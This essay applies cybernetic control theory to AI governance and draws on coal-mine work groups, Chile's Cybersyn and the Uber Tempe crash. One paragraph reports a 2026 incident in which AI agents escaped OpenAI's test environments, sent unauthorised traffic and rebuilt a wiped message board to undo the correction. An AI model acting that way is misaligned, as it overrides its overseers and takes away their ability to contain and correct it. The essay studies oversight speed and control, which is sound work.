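# Can monitoring, approval and correction keep complex AI-enabled systems stable?

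## What control by feedback needs in order to work

A socio-technical system is a set of people, organisations, rules and machines whose joint behaviour none of them determines alone. One example is a hospital emergency department that uses software to help sort its patients. The software ranks the patients, nurses follow or ignore the ranking, managers set staffing by the length of the queue, and each of these actions affects the cases the software ranks next. Such a system is stable when the quantities that matter, such as the share of serious cases that wait too long, stay within acceptable bounds or return to them after a disturbance. The department can be stable in this sense even as its staff, software and patients all change.

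Most plans for governing AI rely on three instruments. Monitoring means collecting information on what a system does so that someone can intervene. For example, the hospital counts how often the software ranks a serious case too low. Approval requires someone to permit an action or product before it goes ahead. A nurse may have to confirm each ranking, or a public authority may have to clear the software before any hospital installs it. Corrective control means acting to return a system to a target after it has departed from it, as when the hospital sees missed cases rise and reinstalls last month's version.

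Order can also arise without a supervisor who rules on each case. In continuous interaction, the parts of a system keep adjusting to one another directly. For example, a nurse sees a patient turn pale, moves him forward and tells the doctor. An incentive is a reward, price, liability or penalty that makes the wanted behaviour worthwhile for whoever chooses it, such as a contract under which the software's maker pays for missed cases. In practice these methods are combined with monitoring and with each other. The contract, for example, needs monitoring because the maker pays nothing unless somebody counts the missed cases.

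Laws and standards often use the term "human oversight" for much of this. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) separates control from oversight. Control is operational and happens before or during a system's use, through a hard limit in the code, for example, or a person who can stop an action while it is under way. Oversight happens afterwards or belongs to policy and management, and it includes audits, appeals, liability and accident reports. Oversight that is meant to prevent harm always needs control as well. An anomaly detector, for example, can prevent harm only if the person it alerts can stop or change the system. Similarly, approval is control only if the approver could refuse in practice. Manheim and Homewood describe arrangements in which a person's approval is a formality because the machine has in effect already decided.

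Control requires either that someone has defined in advance what the system may do, or that a person can judge in real time whether to allow an action. A fuel-injection pump runs too fast for human judgement, but engineers can still control it because they have formalised the situations it will meet. Manheim and Homewood think that nobody can design adequate controls with present methods when the context shifts and the system's scope of action is unbounded.

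### Once round the loop

Corrective control works through a feedback loop, in which the measured result of one action shapes the next. The theory of such loops is part of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, organisms and organisations. In cybernetics, a regulator is anything that keeps a quantity within bounds. It can be a valve, a nurse or a committee.

A thermostat controlling a boiler shows the whole feedback loop. Its sensor reads 18 °C, two degrees below the target of 20 °C. A rule uses that error to decide that the boiler should switch on, and the boiler heats the room. The next reading includes the effect of that heat, and the loop repeats. A wall thermometer performs only the first step, like an inspector who can publish findings but do nothing else. If the boiler fires only after a tenant presses a button, there is an approval step between decision and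 action, and heating the room on a cold night depends on the tenant being awake to press it.

A feedback loop can have all the steps and still fail to provide control, which *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The paper gives the examples of a heating system too weak for a blizzard and a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year, which would be useless however good the boiler was.

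A loop of this kind can also act only after an error has occurred. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, contrast this error-controlled regulation with regulation that responds to the cause of a disturbance. In their example, a cow's brain regulates by error when it raises heat production after the blood has cooled. But when ice-cold air blows past the cow, the temperature in its brain rises with no initial drop, because nerves in the skin detect the cold and the body starts heating early. Conant and Ashby argue that error control always leaves some variation in the outcome, while regulation from causes could in principle leave none.

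That is a good argument for acting before harm occurs, which is what approval and built-in limits attempt. But a regulator that works from causes has to be built to detect particular causes, as the cow's skin detects cold because cold has long been a threat to cows. A thermostat, by contrast, corrects a cold room whether the reason is frost or an open window. Prevention therefore suits dangers that somebody has already identified, and correction has to deal with the rest after they have done some damage.

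### How many different responses are enough

A regulator that sees every disturbance perfectly and at once may still fail because it has too few different responses. Ashby (1956) called the number of distinguishable states or responses that something can have its variety. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, he made the problem precise with a game played on a table. One player, D, picks a disturbance, which is a row. The other player, R, sees the row and picks a response, which is a column. The cell where the row and column meet is the outcome, and R tries to keep the number of different outcomes as small as possible.

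Here is such a table with 12 disturbances, 3 responses and outcomes lettered a to l. No letter occurs twice in any column, so if R always gave the same response, every change of disturbance would change the outcome.

| Disturbance | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **a** | i | e |
| 2 | **b** | j | f |
| 3 | **c** | k | g |
| 4 | **d** | l | h |
| 5 | e | **a** | i |
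| 6 | f | **b** | j |
| 7 | g | **c** | k |
| 8 | h | **d** | l |
| 9 | i | e | **a** |
| 10 | j | f | **b** |
| 11 | k | g | **c** |
| 12 | l | h | **d** |

By choosing the cells in bold, R limits the game to four outcomes, a to d. R cannot limit it to three, because each letter occurs at most once in a column. Three letters therefore fill at most nine cells across the three columns, and R needs an acceptable cell in each of the twelve rows. The same is true of any table of this size that obeys the column condition. In general, with r disturbances and c responses, at least r/c outcomes remain. This is the law of requisite variety, which Ashby summarized by saying that only variety can destroy variety. The bound is only a minimum, and in a less convenient table R might be left with many more than four outcomes.

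The law also has a form for disturbances that are not equally likely. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits, roughly the number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions that it takes to find out which possibility has occurred. Write E for the outcome. Then

H(E) ≥ H(E|R) = H(D|R) ≥ H(D) − H(R)

where H(E|R) is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains for someone who knows the response. Knowing the response cannot add to the average uncertainty, hence the first inequality. The equality comes from the column condition: once the response is known, each disturbance has its own outcome, so the two are equally uncertain. The last step holds because a response can carry at most H(R) bits of information about the disturbance. With 12 equally likely disturbances H(D) is about 3.58 bits, and three responses give R at most 1.58. Two bits are left over, which is the uncertainty of four equally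 likely outcomes.

The last step also shows why a regulator gains little from a long list of powers alone. If it chose among a thousand responses at random, its responses would have high entropy but would regulate nothing, because they would carry no information about the disturbance. Adding more responses than the sensor has distinguishable readings doesn't help either. If R has twelve responses and a sensor with three possible readings, any fixed rule for acting on the readings will use at most three of the twelve, and four outcomes will remain, as before. An agency with many sanctions is limited in the same way if its reporting form distinguishes only three cases.

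The law depends mostly on the condition that no outcome repeats within a column of the table, and real systems often fail to meet it. If each outcome could occur twice in a column, the minimum number of outcomes would drop from four to two. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the example of a bacterium that has only two actions, more random movement or less, yet copes with a complicated environment of food and poisons. Much of the variety in its surroundings dies out without any matching response. Buffers also reduce variety in engineered systems. Thick walls, for example, keep a room at nearly the same temperature through a hundred different gusts of wind before the thermostat does anything.

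The law also concerns only the number of different outcomes, not how good they are, and four different outcomes may all be acceptable. This is another reason why a thermostat with two responses, on and off, can cope with a wide range of weather, because its owner does not care about the difference between 19.6 and 20.1 degrees. The thermostat can also change its response every few minutes, and ten successive on-or-off settings make 1,024 possible sequences.

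For such reasons, Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls the law "a limited tautology" and warns that designers who take it for an empirical truth may overlook workable controllers. The criticism is fair, though "tautology" is a harsh word for a theorem. The conclusion follows with certainty from the assumptions, but somebody still has to show that a given hospital or market satisfies them. The law does help designers identify what to change if too many bad outcomes get through. They can add responses, improve the sensor, reduce disturbances by restricting what the system may do, or build in slack so that many disturbances no longer matter.

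### What delay does

The table does not represent time. Real regulators act on old information, and a correction that would have worked immediately can make matters worse if it comes late.

Let e(t) be the error at step t, the distance between the quantity and its target. Suppose the regulator removes a fraction k of the current error at every step:

e(t+1) = e(t) − k·e(t) = (1 − k)·e(t)

The error shrinks whenever 1 − k is between −1 and 1, so the loop settles for any k between 0 and 2. With k = 1.2, the regulator overreacts by a fifth, and an error of 1 becomes −0.2, then 0.04, then −0.008. The system overshoots the target each time but is soon close to it.

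Now let the same regulator work from a measurement that is one step old:

e(t+1) = e(t) − k·e(t−1)

The error again starts at 1 after a period with no error. At the first step the regulator still has the old reading of zero and does nothing, so the error stays at 1. The error then runs −0.2, −1.4, −1.16, 0.52, 1.91, 1.29, −1.01, −2.55, and the swings continue to grow without limit. When the error is −0.2, the quantity has already passed its target, but the regulator is still responding to the earlier error of 1 and pushes it further away, to −1.4.

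Solutions in which each step multiplies the error by a number λ must satisfy λ² − λ + k = 0. For k above one quarter, both values of λ are complex numbers of size √k, so the error oscillates and its swings change by a factor of √k per step. The swings die away only if k is below 1. One step of delay has therefore halved the range of safe corrections, and k = 1.2, which was harmless without delay, now enlarges the swings by nearly 10 per cent per step. The limit on k falls to about 0.62 with two steps of delay and about 0.15 with ten.

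A late regulator can therefore stay stable by making small corrections. With one step of delay and k = 0.25, the error runs 1, 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.31, with no overshoot. But a regulator with no delay and k = 1 would have removed the error in a single step, and new disturbances keep arriving during the slower correction. Stronger corrections do not make up for the delay, so an agency that discovers it has been reacting late and decides to react harder brings the system closer to instability.

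These equations describe one quantity that responds in proportion to each adjustment. Few social systems behave this way, so the numbers don't apply to them, but the same mechanism operates wherever people correct a quantity using outdated reports. The effect of a delay depends on how many steps it lasts, so a committee that still meets monthly becomes a slower regulator if the system it supervises starts to change daily.

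### Does a regulator need a model of what it regulates?

Delay would cause fewer problems for a regulator that could predict, and prediction requires some sort of model. The title of Conant and Ashby's paper is a much stronger claim, that every good regulator must be a model of its system. Writers on management, brains and AI often cite the result, but it is narrower than the title.

The set-up resembles the game above. The system has states S, the regulator has responses R, and a table fixes the outcome Z for each pair of state and response. The states occur with known, constant frequencies. A regulator is a rule that gives the probabilities of its responses for every state, and the best regulators minimize the entropy of Z. Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest of the best regulators use exactly one response for each state. The response is then a function of the state, R = h(S), which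 is all that "model" means in the theorem.

Suppose that one of the best regulators, in some state, sometimes gives a response that leads to outcome z₁ and sometimes one that leads to a different outcome z₂. Shifting a little probability from one response to the other, in whichever direction makes the frequencies of the two outcomes more unequal, always lowers entropy. The new regulator would then be better than one of the best, which is a contradiction. So all the responses that a best regulator uses in a given state lead to the same outcome, and it can use just one of them without doing any worse.

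Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, note that the original good regulator theorem covers only regulators without needless complexity, as John Baez and John Wentworth had already observed in blog posts of 2016 and 2021. Wentworth also objected that the proof lets the regulator read the state of the system directly, so it never has to work out what that state is. A device that copied its input to its output would count as a model, and so would one that gave the same response in every state, if that were optimal. Low entropy in the outcome is also a strange way to judge a regulator, since a heating system that reliably kept a house at 3 °C would score perfectly.

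Wentworth also described conditions under which a regulator would have to keep a model in a fuller sense. The regulator receives some information early and must compress it into a limited memory, and later information determines which task it faces. If the possible tasks are varied enough, the smallest memory that still allows the best performance on all of them holds exactly the probabilities of the system's states, given the early information.

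Virgo and colleagues take a different approach. They call an agent a good regulator if some set of joint states of agent and environment lies wholly inside the acceptable region and the pair never leaves that set once it has entered. For a thermostat, the acceptable region might be all states in which the room is between 19 and 25 °C. They then say that an agent in a given internal state "believes" the environment is in one of the states paired with that internal state in the set. These beliefs update consistently as the agent acts and receives new readings. An observer can therefore interpret every good regulator as having a model of its environment, without assuming simplicity or full information.

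However, the model may be trivial. The theorem applies even to a doorstop, which keeps a door where people want it. The doorstop can be interpreted as having a single belief, that the door is somewhere acceptable and will stay so, and this belief never changes. The interpretation is more useful for a detective eliminating suspects, whose beliefs change with every clue. The observer also chooses the goal and decides where the agent's boundary lies. Virgo and colleagues therefore do not conclude that designers must always begin by building a model.

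This matters for claims about supervising AI. Chin and colleagues cite the 1970 theorem to support the claim that a decision-maker must have a good model of its environment, covering every feature necessary for control. The theorem does not prove this, and a supervisor with one narrow job, such as cutting the power above a fixed temperature, can do it well while understanding very little. The claim may well be sound advice for someone who supervises a changing system and cannot know what problems will come up, and Wentworth's conditions suggest why.

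### The theory applied to AI

Some authors use these requirements as a blueprint. *The Social Responsibility Stack* (Basir, 2025) sets out AI governance as a closed control loop with six layers. The organisation turns values such as fairness into measurable limits, studies how the system and its users will affect each other, and builds safeguards into the software. It then tracks how people rely on the system, audits the system in use, and gives a governance board the final say over thresholds and major interventions. The loop uses four signals: how far the system's treatment of different groups has drifted from a baseline, how much room for human decision remains, how much mental burden the system places on its users, and how well they understand its explanations. The system counts as admissible while every signal stays within its threshold. Otherwise, the organisation must intervene by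 throttling a function, adding human review, retraining the model or restoring an earlier version.

For software that sorts emergency patients, Basir would limit how much the rate of missed serious cases can differ between demographic groups, and require at least 80 per cent of decisions to leave room for meaningful human review. Basir would also withhold approval from a design until every value on the list has a metric, a threshold and a safeguard.

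The scheme's merit is that someone must write down what the organisation will measure and how it will respond to a bad reading, both of which many codes of ethics omit. As control theory, it is still incomplete. Basir writes the system's next state as a function of its present state, the intervention and the disturbances, but leaves that function abstract and acknowledges that the design carries no guarantee under all disturbances. Without the function, nobody can tell how strongly a correction will affect the system, and so whether it will stabilise it or make it oscillate. The model measures time in audit windows. If a hospital audits monthly and its board acts on figures three months old, k must stay below about 0.45 to keep even the simple equation above stable.

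The four signals also limit the scheme, because two different failures that produce the same readings will get the same treatment. Restoring an earlier version is also a weaker remedy than it looks, since it brings back the old software but doesn't change the habits that nurses and patients have formed around the new one.

Chin and colleagues use the same theory to warn that AI can take control away from people without gaining any itself, by adding variety to their surroundings. Courts receive AI-generated false evidence, and journals receive AI-written submissions, in forms and quantities that judges and editors cannot handle. AI can also reduce what overseers are able to do, when staff lose skills through disuse or when a company dismisses people whose work the software then fails to do. Chin and colleagues count only the responses that an organisation will make in practice, given its rules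 and habits, and not every response it could make.

Chin and colleagues sometimes propose incentives, which they consider an indirect form of control, instead of tighter supervision. A delivery company, for example, cannot steer each truck, so it sets the routes, offers drivers a bonus for reaching a delivery target and leaves the driving and parcel handling to them. Chin and colleagues also describe a trade-off in which rules that keep a driver in line with the company's goals usually remove some of the responses he would need when a road is closed.

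In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) focus on the speed of oversight. They want AI laboratories to publish how long each new generation of systems took to build and how long an independent team took to complete a predefined review. Their chief example is a 2026 incident in which AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as programs and websites, broke out of OpenAI's internal test environments. Engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but grasped its wider significance only after an audit in July. When OpenAI wiped a message board that the agents had been using, the agents built another within days of the tests restarting. They could undo a correction in a few days, far less than the two months it took to recognise the problem.

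Rosenbacke and colleagues present the comparison between building time and checking time as only a warning sign, because a review's length does not show how good it is. They do not derive a general ratio between the two from one incident. They want to expose "review debt", the unresolved findings that a laboratory carries from one generation of systems into the next.

Both papers use Ashby's law of requisite variety as an analogy. Using it as a proof would require listing the disturbances, responses and outcomes, and checking that, for any given response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Nobody has done this for a court, a laboratory or a democracy. Chin and colleagues also stretch "variety" to cover physical power, so that a heater too weak for a blizzard lacks variety. But Ashby counts distinct responses, so a heater with a hundred settings has a great deal of variety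 even if they are all too weak to keep the room from freezing. Rosenbacke and colleagues make a sound argument about speed, but it rests on how delayed feedback behaves, and the law of requisite variety adds nothing to it.

The arithmetic does apply strictly to some narrow designs. A filter that sorts a million kinds of request into three alarm levels can trigger at most three different automatic responses. Whether three are too few depends on how many kinds of request do the same harm and how much harm people will accept, which are both empirical questions.

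The social theorists Watson and Brezovec, whom Chin and colleagues discuss, object to the idea of a regulator standing outside the system it regulates. They hold that an outsider cannot command a social system and can only disturb it, after which the system responds according to its own logic. Chin and colleagues reply that their own meaning of control is very nearly what these critics recommend, which is to observe a system closely and shape its conditions. They add that without the word "control", one could not tell an institution that steers effectively from one that no longer does. The reply counts against the claim that control is an illusion, but it leaves open whether the supervisor or the people doing the work should hold control. Researchers faced that question in British coal mines long before anyone asked it about AI.

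## British coal mines: supervised shifts and self-regulating groups

In 1949 the Tavistock Institute, a social research centre in London, was studying how British industry could raise output without much new capital. Coal was the country's main source of power, but in the newly nationalised mines productivity had not kept pace with mechanisation, men were leaving for factory jobs, and those who stayed missed about a fifth of their shifts. Ken Bamforth, a former miner training at the Institute, returned to his old colliery in South Yorkshire. In a new seam there, he found groups of men who exchanged jobs and shifts among themselves and needed very little supervision. Trist (1981), in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, recalls that these groups had high output, few accidents and little absence, while the conventional parts of the same pit had the industry's usual problems. The men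 had proposed the arrangement themselves, adapting one that miners had used before mechanisation.

For their 1951 analysis, Trist and Bamforth interviewed twenty miners at length, as well as managers and trainers, according to *A Review of Sociotechnical Systems Theory* (Walker, Stanton and colleagues, 2008). Before mechanisation, a small group did the whole job at its own stretch of coal and led itself, because no outsider could supervise it continuously underground. Trist and Bamforth called this "responsible autonomy". The new machinery brought narrow, specialised jobs that required a new layer of supervision. Trist concluded that researchers should study a workplace as a single socio-technical system, because engineers who perfect only the machinery may damage the working relations it depends on.

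### One job over three shifts

Under the mechanised method, miners took coal from a long wall, or face, in a cycle of three shifts. Cuttermen undercut the coal with electric machines, and a driller prepared it for blasting. On the next shift, fillers shovelled the loose coal onto a conveyor and propped up the roof as they went. Pullers then moved the conveyor and the steel supports forward while stonemen extended the tunnels.

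Stability here meant keeping this cycle on schedule to finish every day. The pit hoisted coal only at set times and never at night, so a team that fell behind could not catch up just by working longer.

Trist, Higgin and colleagues' *Alternative Work Organizations*, a revision of two chapters from their 1963 book *Organizational Choice*, describes a conventional panel, which was a pair of such faces with a tunnel between them. Its 38 men belonged to 14 groups, each with its own task and its own pay. The mine paid cuttermen by the yard and fillers by the ton, so cuttermen did not worry about coal they left for the fillers to dig out, and fillers took little care over where they set the props that pullers would have to remove. Pullers left old props in the path of the cutting machine.

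The men who had made a fault were therefore the only ones who could have corrected it at once, and they had no reason to. The next group discovered it after that shift had ended. By then a deputy, the lowest-ranking supervisor, could only arrange for someone to clear up. Fillers left an average of 11 per cent of the coal behind, and management paid the pullers to shovel it, then sent extra men to help the pullers finish their own work. The lowest-ranking official responsible for the whole cycle was the undermanager, who was three ranks above the coal face and too far away for immediate control.

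About a third of the panel's working time went on tasks outside the normal cycle. Unavoidable causes accounted for 7 per cent of working time, and extra work that one group made for another accounted for 25 per cent. Nobody objected to inheriting such work, because the mine paid for it.

Corrective control also added to the disturbances. Supervisors took men off repair work to help on faces that were behind schedule, which left the haulage system in poor condition. Its failures then delayed the faces again. The overman in charge of the night shift was supposed to use it for maintenance and preparation but spent much of it catching up.

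Senior officials could see the output and the costs but did not see a problem. They had praised the seam as a normal, regular producer. Over the years they had come to treat its existing performance as natural, so there was no gap between target and result for them to correct. When the researchers first presented their findings, managers dismissed them as a special case.

### The group that ran its own cycle

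The researchers compared this panel with a "composite" one at a neighbouring pit, in the same seam and with the same cutting technology. The composite panel's 41 men formed a single group, divided their pay equally and rotated between tasks and shifts by a system of their own. A shift that finished its task early went straight on to the next task, which was impossible on the conventional panel because that task belonged to another group.

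| | Conventional panel | Composite panel |
|---|---|---|
| Groups with separate pay | 14 | 1 |
| Working time spent outside the normal cycle | 32% | under 1% |
| Cycles running late after the filling shift | 69% | 5% |
| Cycles running early after the filling shift | 0% | 22% |
| Weeks worked before the first lost cycle | 12 | 65 |
| Extra men needed | 6% a week on average | none |
| Absence, as a share of possible shifts | 20.0% | 8.2% |
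| Output per man per shift | 3.5 tons | 5.3 tons |
| Output as a share of estimated potential | 78% | 95% |

The raw output figures exaggerate the difference, because the composite panel had thicker coal and better haulage. Trist and colleagues therefore estimated what each panel could have produced in its own conditions. By that measure the composite panel did about 22 per cent better, compared with 51 per cent in raw tonnage. The adjustment favours the conventional panel, because its haulage was poor partly as a result of the way the panel worked.

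When the composite group fell behind, it worked faster or did the most urgent tasks and left the others for later. When it was well ahead, the fillers kept the lead they had inherited but did not extend it, because too large a lead could have disrupted the rest of the seam. The group thus regulated the cycle in both directions, using what its members could see at the face.

The composite panel still had supervisors, but their work changed. Deputies on the conventional panel had spent much of their time bargaining over a price list that ran to 170 items in one quarter, whereas the composite panel's list had only seven. Deputies on the composite panel could pay more attention to safety and to the supplies the face would need, though some felt at first that their jobs had vanished. One of the three overmen became unnecessary, and the night shift could do its maintenance. The manager said, "I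 don't know that I have these faces in my pit." Management and the union had negotiated for a year to reach this arrangement.

A second comparison, between two composite panels in the same pit, shows in more detail how such groups handle problems. The two panels had the same equipment, wage agreement and training, and each divided its pay equally. In one panel, most men kept to a single job in a single place. In the other, the composite panel from the first comparison, men moved freely between jobs and between the two faces. Over 20 months the panels lost only 12.5 of 730 scheduled cycles, or 1.7 per cent. The rotating panel consistently extracted 2 to 3 percentage points more of the available coal.

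In the last five months the coal grew thinner and the layers of stone thicker, and each filler had to move up to 17.5 tons a shift. Single-day absences doubled in the fixed-job team but hardly changed in the rotating one. The fixed-job men tried to make up any delay within the shift that inherited it, however hard they had to work. The rotating men knew from experience what each shift could manage, so they made up delays over two or three shifts. They also kept the least fit and least experienced men away from the most critical tasks while conditions were bad.

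Neither team could overcome the geology, and the mine eventually stopped both panels. The teams also could not change the terms of their bonus without a new agreement with management. The bonus depended on the volume of coal, so as the stone increased they worked harder for less money.

### Rules for designing work

Albert Cherns, an associate of the Tavistock Institute, condensed this research into nine design principles in 1976. One principle, as Psych Safety's *The Principles of Sociotechnical Design* summarises it, is that the people who first meet a deviation should deal with it as close as possible to where it arises. Correcting deviations there shortens the delay in the feedback loop. A filler can reset a crooked prop in a minute, whereas a complaint about it has to pass through the next shift and a deputy. Early correction also reduces the variety of problems to handle. The crooked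 prop is a single fault when the filler sees it, but by the next day it may have slowed the pullers, obstructed the cutting machine and caused a dispute about pay.

Under Cherns's principle of minimal critical specification, designers should specify only what is essential, because each unnecessary rule removes responses that somebody may need later. The composite team, for example, had to keep to the pit's coal-hoisting times, but nobody outside the team prescribed who would fill and who would pull. A related principle, incompletion, is that a design is never finished. *Our Evolving Heritage of STSD* explains the two principles together as a way to keep options open for future workers and unforeseen events.

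Cherns also wanted people to have overlapping skills. If three workers each know a different task, they can be assigned in only one way, and a task stops whenever its worker is ill. If all three know every task, they can be assigned in six ways, and when one is absent the other two can cover the most urgent tasks. Trist contrasts this with keeping spare people for each job, and writes that multiple skills "immensely increase the response repertoire of the group". Men on the composite panel worked at 3.6 main tasks on average, compared with exactly one on the conventional panel.

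These are applications of requisite variety, and they involve a choice that organisations well beyond mining also face. Walker and colleagues, who wanted to reform military command, take this choice from the organisation theorists Sitter, Hertog and Dankbaar. An organisation in complicated surroundings can add specialist staff and reporting systems to give the centre more information and more possible responses. Or it can simplify its structure and give workers more complex jobs, so that the centre has fewer problems to handle.

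But workers who are close to a problem also need a reason to fix it. The conventional cutterman stood next to the coal he had left behind and had no reason to dig it out. A group also needs information about the rest of the process. Mumford, in *Socio-technical Design*, distinguishes semi-autonomous groups, which have authority to decide but may lack the means, such as an adequate information system, from self-managing groups, which have both the authority and the knowledge. Some disturbances also start outside the group. The composite panel still needed its deputies because even skilled miners at the coal face could not produce more empty tubs when the haulage ran short of them.

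### Autonomy or pay?

The evidence from the mines is detailed but limited. The first comparison involved two panels, which the researchers chose as the most extreme examples they had met. Trist and colleagues acknowledge that the best conventional faces would outproduce the weaker composite ones. They consider the direction of the effect established, but not its size. The composite men had also chosen their own teammates, so their teams may have differed from ordinary ones even before anyone changed how they were organised.

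Pay is a more serious difficulty. On the conventional panel, each group earned money for its own task and extra for clearing up after the others. On the composite panel, 42 per cent of possible earnings depended on the output of the whole team. This would have encouraged men to avoid making work for each other even under close supervision. In *A Reappraisal of Sociotechnical Systems Theory*, John Kelly (1978) argued that changes in pay could explain much of the improvement that Tavistock researchers had credited to autonomy.

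Pay is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A shared bonus would have given a conventional filler a reason to start the next task when he finished early, but he would still have lacked permission and perhaps the skill. Freedom to change tasks might have achieved equally little if the 14 groups had kept their separate wages. The mining study therefore supports the combination of shared pay, broad skills and self-regulation, but does not show how much each contributed. In the second comparison, both teams had the same pay system, and the team with more rotation still did better. However, both teams regulated themselves, so the result supports flexible jobs but does not show what happens when supervisors intervene less.

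Toby Wall, Nigel Kemp and colleagues (1986) came closer to testing that in *Outcomes of Autonomous Workgroups*, a long-term field experiment in a British confectionery factory. Production workers in autonomous groups allocated jobs among themselves and organised much of their daily work. Their satisfaction with the work itself rose and stayed higher, while their satisfaction with matters such as pay and conditions rose only for a time. Wall and colleagues found no clear effect on motivation, mental health or individual performance, but the company gained because it needed fewer supervisors.

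That is a much smaller benefit than the one in the mines, perhaps partly because the work was different. On a longwall, bad work in one shift did great damage in the next, so there was a lot for self-regulation to prevent. Morgeson et al. count the factory experiment among several studies of team-based work with mixed results. They also cite some studies that found clear benefits and one that found harm. They suggest that many organisations may have introduced teams where the work did not call for them.

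### Stafford Beer and the Chilean telex network

Socio-technical researchers came to favour local autonomy by watching people work, and Stafford Beer, a British management consultant, reached a similar position through cybernetics. He reasoned from Ashby's law that no head office could have enough different responses for all the problems its factories faced. He concluded that the factories would have to handle most of those problems themselves, and that head office should restrict them only as much as was needed to hold the organisation together.

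Beer set out the resulting "viable system model" in *Brain of the Firm* (1972). The model identifies five functions any organisation needs to survive in a changing environment. Operating units do the work and largely run themselves. A coordinating function, which may be no more than a shared timetable, keeps them from disrupting one another's work. Day-to-day management divides resources between the units and checks on them with occasional audits. A fourth function is to monitor the outside world and plan for change, and the fifth is to settle policy when present and future demands conflict. Each operating unit contains the same five functions on a smaller scale. In a coal mine, the composite team would be an operating unit, the hoisting timetable would provide coordination, and the undermanager would handle resources for the seam.

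Beer had a chance to apply the model on a national scale in 1971, when Salvador Allende's government in Chile asked him to help manage its growing number of nationalised enterprises. The project, Cybersyn, used telex machines, which send typed messages over a wire, to collect a few figures from each enterprise, such as output, stocks of raw materials and absence. A computer in Santiago checked these for unusual changes. It was meant to warn the enterprise first, and higher levels would be told only if the enterprise failed to solve the problem within an agreed time. Beer's team wanted daily figures, but data and warnings often came late. In *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011), the historian Eden Medina describes a manager who noticed that a coal shortage threatened his production, travelled to the mine and solved the problem. Cybersyn's warning about the shortage reached him several days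 later.

The telex machines proved more useful than the computer. In October 1972 truck owners opposed to Allende stopped work across the country, threatening supplies of food, fuel and raw materials. Officials used the network to ask where goods were short, which roads were open and which trucks were still running, and sent about 2,000 messages a day. The messages still passed through a control centre in Santiago, but people could describe whatever problem they had and get an answer quickly, without waiting for a change to show up in a fixed set of statistics. The strike ended in early November, after Allende brought military officers into his cabinet. The network helped keep goods moving but did not settle the dispute.

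## Driverless cars: people who watch and people who are asked

The composite miners could keep their cycle on schedule because they were at the coal face doing the work. In a driverless car, software does the work and a person has a smaller role. A test driver may sit behind the wheel, watch the road and take over if the software goes wrong. Or the car may drive unwatched and send a question to a remote worker when it encounters something unclear. Both arrangements are meant to keep the car from hitting anyone and, once a city has hundreds of such cars, to keep traffic moving. A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 showed how monitoring by a test driver can fail, and a power cut in San Francisco in 2025 showed how relying on remote workers to answer questions can fail.

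### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own driving software. An Uber employee, the "vehicle operator", sat in the driver's seat with instructions to watch the road and take control in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs what happened from the car's sensors and cabin camera.

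| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman by radar, classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Detects an unknown object partly in the car's lane, plans to steer round it | Still looking down |
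| 1.2 | Predicts a collision, holds back braking for one second | Still looking down |
| 1 | Still holds back braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm, starts a plan to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel |

The sensors detected the woman in good time, but the software could not predict her path. Whenever it changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It predicted that an object classified as a "vehicle" would drive along its lane and that one classified as "other" would stay where it was. Uber also had not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although it trained its operators to expect them.

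Uber had added the one-second pause because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but she got no alert when it began. When it ended, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the crash, not just to soften the impact. The design therefore relied on the operator in this situation, but the alarm gave her a fifth of a second, so she could have helped only by noticing the woman herself. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice her and start reacting in time to prevent the collision.

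She was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent 34 per cent of the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the phone, once for 26.5 seconds without a break.

Uber had removed or neglected several safeguards that might have made up for this. The Volvo came with its own emergency braking system, which Uber switched off in autonomous mode because the two systems' radars shared frequencies and the brakes could not rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its braking system avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. Until the autumn of 2017, Uber's test cars had also carried a second employee, who took notes on a laptop. After a new tablet made note-taking simpler, Uber dropped the second employee, which allowed it to run more cars.

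The cabin camera could have exposed the habit earlier, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. From those they reviewed between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The penalty was severe, but operators had little reason to expect it. Uber relied on this operator to monitor the road, but investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed her recordings before the crash.

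### Why people are bad at watching machines

Psychologists had known for decades that watching is difficult. During the Second World War, Norman Mackworth studied why British radar operators missed submarines late in their watches. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he had volunteers spend two hours watching a pointer that moved round a blank dial one step per second, and press a key when it occasionally jumped two steps. They missed about 15 per cent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and roughly a quarter or more in each later half-hour. Men who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest did not get worse like this.

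This kind of fatigue explains little about the Tempe crash. The operator had been on public roads for only 39 minutes, and her longest look away came in the first half of the trip. The NTSB instead describes her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop checking a system properly because it seldom fails. She had completed that route 73 times in autonomous mode. Research reviewed by the NTSB shows that people detect failures less well when failures are rare, so they tend to supervise software less well as it becomes more reliable.

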